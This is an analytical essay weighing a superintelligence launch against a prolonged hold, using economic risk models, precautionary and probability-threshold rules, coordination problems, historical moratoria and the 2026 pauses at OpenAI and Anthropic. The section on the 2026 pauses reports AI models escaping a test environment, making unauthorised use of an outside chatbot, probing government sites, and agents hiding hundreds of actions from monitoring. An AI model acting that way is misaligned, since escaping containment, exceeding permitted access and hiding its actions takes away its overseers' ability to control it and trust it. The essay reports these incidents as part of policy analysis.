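In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, and each of those years carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the growth rate divided by the risk is ten. If η is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the threshold would fall to five, and they should never start under either value of η, because a year of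 life is already worth more than five times consumption.

His second model has a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Future well-being also loses 1% of its weight each year, after allowing for births. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking.

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
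|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If η is 2 or 3, wealth hardly matters. The highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is only slightly higher than for 10% growth, and it is below one in seven because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same benefit. Longer lives matter far more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. Deaths and discounting together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and by itself justifies a risk of 25%.

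Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit. If the combined rate without AI falls to 0.55%, and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit for an η of 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1% because people have more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the combined rate drops to 0.05% and the limit rises to 91%. This example holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, but Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on this. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's life span would still justify a risk of up to 50%.

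Jones assumes that a world without AI faces no existential risk. To compare a one-time AI risk with holding a low yearly risk, we can add a yearly existential risk h that a successful launch removes. The table repeats the case in which AI raises growth to 10% and leaves the death rate unchanged.

| η | h = 0 | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 38% |
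| 3 | 1.9% | 6.6% | 35% |

If η is 2, a yearly risk of 0.1% doubles the limit, so ending that risk is worth about as much as five times the growth. Strong aversion to risk in matters of wealth therefore removes one reason to gamble, but it doesn't settle the choice in favour of the hold, because the answer still depends on h.

### Why two economic models disagree by a factor of thousands

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and reach much lower limits. In their model, a planner acting for humanity can keep growth at 1.75% a year or let AI take over most decisions, which could raise growth to 30%. If η is below 1, the gains are so large that the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At a discount rate of 3%, the highest immediate extinction risk the planner accepts is 45% if η is 1, but only 0.28% if η is 1.5, the value Growiec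 and Prettner consider realistic. If η is 2, it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

Most of the gap comes from how well off people are at the start, though the discount rates also differ a little. Growiec and Prettner assign zero value to a year of life at subsistence consumption. Their published limits fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level, roughly what one gets by measuring a rich country's consumption per person in dollars and setting subsistence at one dollar a year. In their model, people that far above subsistence already have nearly all the well-being that money can buy, so they have almost nothing to gain from the gamble. In Jones's model with an η of 2, life stops being worth living at a seventh of today's consumption, so people have much more to gain.

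The table shows how the limits change if today's consumption is only 50 times subsistence and everything else in their example stays the same.

| η | Growiec and Prettner | Starting at 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The conclusion that the planner should refuse almost any risk therefore holds only if η is above 1 and more wealth would hardly make people happier. The second condition fails for people living on two dollars a day. Jones also expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards.

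The other results depend heavily on discounting. With an η of 1.5, the planner would accept guaranteed extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. At a 3% discount rate, the years after that date make up only 0.28% of the value of the whole future, so the limit on the immediate risk is also 0.28%.

Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might lower the risk from other dangers, but they think that risk is tiny compared with the danger from AI itself. Even a small yearly risk matters in their model, though. If staying without AI carries a yearly risk of 0.1% that a successful launch would end, the limit at an η of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 3.5%. As in Jones's model, people who care little for extra wealth should still pay attention to h.

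Both models use a single number for several attitudes that may differ. Growiec and Prettner warn that η, which describes how far people like to spread their consumption over time, needn't match humanity's willingness to accept the risk of extinction. They also cite Robson and Samuelson's argument that natural selection should make creatures more averse to dangers that strike everyone together than to equal dangers that strike individuals separately. Jones's model treats a certain loss of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, and he notes that many people would disagree. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept a lower one-time risk to cure disease, because diseases mostly kill people separately. That view gives them no reason to prefer the hold's yearly risk, since an existential catastrophe during the hold would also strike everyone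 at once.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

So far r has been fixed, apart from what research achieves during a wait, but people can also pay to lower it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway, with a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model ignores future generations and sets η at 2.

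The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

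Jones's inputs are guesses, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective. According to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones thinks the right amount is at least 1% of GDP and far more than anyone spends now.

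Growiec and Prettner report much larger sums. Even with an η of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That is the most the planner would give up to remove the whole risk for certain, whereas Jones asks how much to spend on measures that may not work well.

The same valuation of life applies to holding. If a ban on superintelligence and its supporting measures removed a yearly risk of 0.1%, an American should be willing to pay about $10,000 a year, or 12% of GDP per head, for them. Curved utility favours spending on safety under either option. People who can spend effectively on r while they wait have a further reason not to launch today.

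### Rules against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors accept cost-benefit analysis for damage that stays local, because others survive and learn from it, but reject it for damage that could spread everywhere and never heal. They call this second danger ruin, and want the people who propose an action that risks it to show that the action is safe, even if nobody has evidence that it is harmful.

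Building a superintelligence fits their description of a dangerous action well, since a failure would be worldwide and permanent, and a 10% risk is far more than the rule would allow. But their main reason for the rule is that small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who keeps taking a gamble with a tiny chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, however good each gamble looks separately. This reasoning also applies to the hold, which repeats such a gamble every year at a constant risk.

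The rule can therefore favour either option, depending on how we make it precise. If it means minimising the total chance of ruin over a chosen period, it is equivalent to the break-even formula and favours the gamble when that period is longer than the break-even horizon. If it means never taking more than, say, a 1% risk in a single decision, it forbids the launch but permits another year of holding at a 0.1% risk, even though ten such years add up to about 1%. If it requires proof of safety only from people who want to change something, it favours the hold, because only launching counts as a change.

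The last version is the most common in practice and the hardest to defend here. Taleb and his co-authors trust nature partly because it has gone so long without destroying itself. That record is a good reason to live with the natural risk of extinction, which is at most about one in a million a year. Engineered viruses and nuclear weapons have no such record, so a hold that still includes them needs its own proof of safety.

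The physicist Ole Peters has a different worry about averages. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he criticises economists for averaging over many imaginary copies of a person, when each real person lives through only one sequence of events. If a coin flip adds 50% to your money on heads and takes away 40% on tails, average wealth grows by 5% a round, so a dollar becomes about $130 on average after a hundred rounds. But a typical player gets about fifty heads and fifty tails, and is left with about half a cent. The average is high only because a few players become very rich. Peters recommends choosing whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time for a single player.

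Many economists reply that an expected-utility maximiser with an η of 1 would refuse this coin toss too, so they see no need for a new theory. Either way, the argument gives a strong reason not to keep repeating a bet that looks good on average but carries a chance of total loss, because no later round can make up for that loss.

Applied to humanity, Peters's argument counts against a hold whose yearly risk never falls. Almost every history of such a hold ends in catastrophe, even though the average wait may be very long. A single 10% gamble that leads to perfect safety ends badly in one history out of ten, and in the other nine civilisation can go on growing. The argument therefore favours the gamble over a very long horizon, but only if people take it just once. If every generation of AI brings another 10% risk, the risk accumulates as it does under the hold, but faster. The argument also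 stops favouring the gamble if the yearly risk falls fast enough, as in Ord's example, where the hold gives a 90.5% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, compared with 90% for the gamble.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The last group of rules goes in the other direction, requiring people to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. The usual reason is that tiny chances of enormous gains can otherwise determine which choice has the highest expected utility. If someone promised you a trillion happy years in exchange for your wallet, handing it over might have the higher expected value even if the chance of getting those years were one in a billion. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should ignore probabilities below some threshold, partly because each of us lives only once and can't rely on averages over many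 tries.

Such a rule is dangerous because someone can make almost any risk small enough to ignore by dividing it up. If we ignore every probability below 0.1%, a yearly risk of 0.05% never counts, although it adds up to 39% over a thousand years. People who followed the rule year by year would hold forever and think they were perfectly safe.

The answer can even depend on how the risk is divided. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in ten thousand, about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old would die within a day, which such people ignore. A yearly risk of 0.05% is above Buffon's threshold, but the same risk counted month by month is about 0.004% at a time, which is below it. A company could do the same with the gamble by splitting a launch with a 10% risk into about 2,100 stages with a 0.005% risk each, all below the threshold.

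Monton's own threshold is much lower, at about one in two quadrillion. At a yearly risk of 0.05%, the risk in a single second is about 30,000 times that, so this threshold does not justify neglecting h. It also leaves the comparison between the gamble and the hold almost unchanged.

In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen considers the argument that the risk of extinction falls below a threshold of this kind, so we may leave it out of our decisions. She replies that plausible estimates of the risk in the next century are well above any reasonable threshold. That reply works for the hold only if people add up the risk over the whole period before comparing it with the threshold. A yearly risk of 0.05% then counts in full over a thousand years, and the company can't get under the threshold by splitting up the launch.

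Even when people apply it to total probabilities, the rule shifts the choice to the hold in some extreme cases. With Buffon's threshold, nobody would accept a launch whose chance of success was below 0.01%, although without a threshold such a launch eventually beats any hold at a constant risk. The rule would also reject a gamble whose whole appeal was a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety, because it would ignore that chance and count only the remaining 10% risk.

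Over very long horizons, the same threshold can favor launching. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance that the hold lasts more than about 9,200 years is below one in ten thousand. Someone who ignored that chance would regard the hold as certain to fail by then, and would prefer any launch with a better than 0.01% chance of lasting safety.

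## Who makes the choice, and whether a long hold can last

Several companies and governments might be able to launch a superintelligence, and each has something to lose by waiting. A hold lasts only while all of them prefer to wait or someone can stop those who don't.

### The actor in the greatest hurry

Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack may put its own yearly risk near 1% even in fairly peaceful times, ten times the 0.1% assumed here for the species. By Binder's rule, if research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch when that risk falls to about 1%, and the government when it falls to about 9%.

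The table is based on an assumed 20% risk for a launch today. The last column gives humanity's chance of a successful launch, including a 0.1% yearly risk during the wait.

| Yearly risk the actor sees in waiting | Highest risk it accepts | Wait | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (humanity as a whole) | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% (a government that fears nuclear war) | 9% | 8 years | 90% |
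| 5% (a government that expects to lose an arms race) | 33% | none | 80% |

The actor with the most to fear sets the launch date for everyone, and this can happen even when that actor estimates the odds correctly.

Errors in estimating the risk are more likely to cause a wrong launch when several developers can each decide to launch. Suppose five developers care only about humanity and would launch at any risk below 10%. The true risk is 20%, but each developer is equally likely to estimate it, independently, at 5%, 20% or 35%. A single developer would launch wrongly a third of the time. With five, the chance that at least one estimates 5% and launches is 87%.

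A government hurries partly because of its rivals, so an agreement with them can change the launch date without changing anyone's values. If a rival's verified halt lowered the government's yearly risk from 1% to 0.3%, the highest one-time risk it would accept would fall from 9% to 3%, and it would wait 19 years before launching instead of 8. Without verification, the government would still fear its rival. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full stop is the danger that authoritarian states might build AI first.

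### When better safety methods bring a launch forward

These different thresholds explain Binder's warning that a new safety method can increase the danger. The method may lead a frightened government to launch while the risk is still too high for humanity's good.

Suppose that in five years a treaty will make everyone wait until the risk is 1%. Without a new method, the government in the middle row would not launch until year eight, so the treaty arrives in time and humanity's chance is 96%. If someone now publishes a method that halves the risk to 10%, that government reaches its threshold within a year and launches, and humanity's chance falls to 91%.

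The loss depends on the treaty, because if nothing would have stopped the government in year eight, the new method only makes it launch seven years sooner at the same 9% risk. That leaves humanity slightly better off, since it spends less time waiting. For the government in the bottom row, which would launch today in any case, halving the risk raises humanity's chance from 80% to 90%. So Binder's warning justifies secrecy only if someone would probably restrain the hasty actor before it reached its threshold, and researchers who expect no such restraint should publish.

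### Ways a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of them work through a few mechanisms.

During a hold, AI development may move to military or secret projects instead of stopping. Bostrom also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each party to an agreement gains by cheating while the others comply. Accusations of cheating could start a conflict even if false.

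Danger may also build up during a pause. If companies stop training new models but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI ability could jump suddenly when training restarts, before people have had a chance to get used to weaker systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until someone can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody can control it any longer.

A badly timed call for a pause can use up people's willingness to listen. In 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, and that people who warned of extinction gradually came to be mocked as "doomers". This is close to what Bostrom fears, but the damage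 didn't last, and in September 2026 Amodei and Altman both called for slower progress. Amodei's explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak to do much harm.

The remaining mechanisms are political. Governments may write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. AI companies may unite in their own defense and push safety researchers aside. Some campaigners may turn violent, and a recession caused by the pause could make countries more hostile to one another.

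Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this. He accepts that a failed campaign could still do good, for example by bringing more money to safety research. He sees some promise in a limited arrangement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Delay that renews itself

A hold can also last too long because officials keep putting off its end. Bostrom's reluctant swimmer illustrates hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's behaviour.

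An example with invented numbers shows how this could delay a launch forever. Suppose approving a launch causes officials 10 units of fear and political trouble that year, and the launch later brings 15 units of benefit. Each year of delay reduces the benefit by 1. Officials who weigh all years equally would launch now, for a net gain of 5.

Now suppose they give everything after the current year half weight. Launching today is worth −10 + 7.5, or −2.5, while launching next year looks worth half of (14 − 10), or 2, so they schedule the launch for next year. When next year comes, launching immediately is worth −3 and waiting another year is worth 1.5, so they reschedule. By the fifth year even a future launch no longer looks worthwhile, and they drop the plan without anyone having decided on a permanent ban.

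A hold tends to break down early when many decision-makers are competing. But competition also guards against endless delay, and a single decision-maker may never end the hold.

### How long earlier moratoria lasted

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before, usually for a few years at most.

| Pause | Length | Who could end it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974–75 | 7 months | the researchers | a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules |
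| Making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, 2012–13 | 1 year | the researchers | they resumed after governments reviewed their safety rules |
| US funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, 2014–17 | 3 years | the US government | officials switched to case-by-case review |
| Nuclear tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1958–61 | almost 3 years | any of the three | the Soviet Union resumed |

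The biologists intended their pauses to be temporary, and the influenza researchers planned to stop for only sixty days, so ending the pauses with better rules was a success. The nuclear case is a better guide to a hold between rivals. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, and the United States followed two weeks later. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union had set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded.

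Some restraint has lasted much longer. The United States tested no nuclear weapon for more than thirty years after 1992, though the treaty banning tests has never come into force. It had already done over a thousand tests, so it gave up little, and seismographs would have picked up a large test by anyone else. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but the temptation to do so was also weak. A binding treaty did not prevent cheating where it was easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme for the rest of the Cold War.

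These cases are too few to give a yearly rate of collapse, but they suggest that a hold lasts longest when the parties give up little and can detect one another's breaches. Companies expect enormous profits from AI, so a hold would require them to give up a lot. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily detect work on algorithms.

### The AI pauses of 2026

The first long interruptions of AI training at leading companies came in 2026.

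| Pause | Length | What prompted it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | a little over 2 weeks | a model's escape from its test environment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | a model's unauthorised use of an outside chatbot | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from November | at least 6 weeks | no incident | Anthropic |

Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work during the first pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the next pause as the company's second in three months. It ended on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had built an "offline world" of stored web pages in which to train its most capable models without an internet connection, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*.

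OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. The same month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed finding several new flaws in its internal systems during a trial review. One flaw let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws, but the episode is still a reason to involve outsiders in the decision to restart.

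Anthropic's delay covers pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model. The company is using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are still continuing, although dozens of engineers have moved from building stronger models to safety and security.

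Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is modest compared with the pace of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a year with a complete six-week stop would produce about 21 months of progress at the old rate.

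How much safer a launch becomes in six weeks depends on how fast research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, it is 19.9% after six weeks. If it falls by 70% a year, the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenario, it is 17.4%.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lowering a 20% risk to 1% would require cutting it by 78% a year over two years, or by 26% a year over ten. Since Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, a purely American slowdown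 would have to achieve nearly all of the reduction within a year.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. The pause could last a few months or several decades, depending on the talks. Under a proposal summarised by Fudan University, laboratories in several countries would instead stop together, with verification, because one that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

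None of the pauses so far was binding. Some forms of coordination between companies are also legally difficult, so Amodei says they need government support. He now wants federal law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He argues that only a law can secure general compliance.

The US government has so far asked for less. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures may make it easier to notice when a pause is needed, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

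### Counting the chance of collapse

The break-even formula assumes that people can hold for as long as they like. Let b be the yearly chance that the hold collapses, and suppose that a hurried launch with a one-time risk r₁ follows at once. If survivors of that launch are perfectly safe, the chance of surviving to year T is

exp(−(h + b)T) + (1 − r₁) × b/(h + b) × (1 − exp(−(h + b)T)).

The first term is the chance that the hold is still in place and no catastrophe has happened. The second is the chance that the hold collapsed before any catastrophe and that humanity survived the launch. A hold with a 2% yearly chance of collapse lasts 50 years on average, but it has a 37% chance of lasting 50 years and a 14% chance of lasting 100.

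The table gives the break-even horizon in years for a gamble taken today with a 10% risk, compared with a hold that carries a yearly risk of 0.1%. If the hold had no chance of collapsing, the horizon would be 105 years.

| Launch risk after a collapse (r₁) | b = 0.5% | b = 2% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 109 | never | never |
| 10% | 85 | 57 | 25 |
| 20% | 59 | 26 | 6 |
| 50% | 31 | 10 | 2 |

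A fragile hold is a poor choice if its collapse sets off a race more dangerous than a launch today. But if people use the time to make the eventual launch safer, even a hold that will probably fail can be better than launching now. With a 2% yearly chance of collapse, the hold is better over any length of time as long as the risk of the later launch, r₁, is below about 5.5%. In that case the collapse helps by ending the yearly risk, which would otherwise make catastrophe certain eventually.

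In practice r₁, the risk humanity faces if the hold collapses, depends on when the collapse comes. Suppose racing doubles the risk from 10% to 20% if the hold collapses today, and research during the hold lowers that risk by 5% a year. If b, the yearly chance of collapse, is 2%, humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 90%, the same as if it had accepted the 10% risk at the start. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year instead, the chance of survival rises to about 92%.

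Improving chips and algorithms have the opposite effect. The promise in Plan A to destroy new data centres after a collapse would lower r₁ only if the parties kept it, and they would have to do so just after losing trust in one another.
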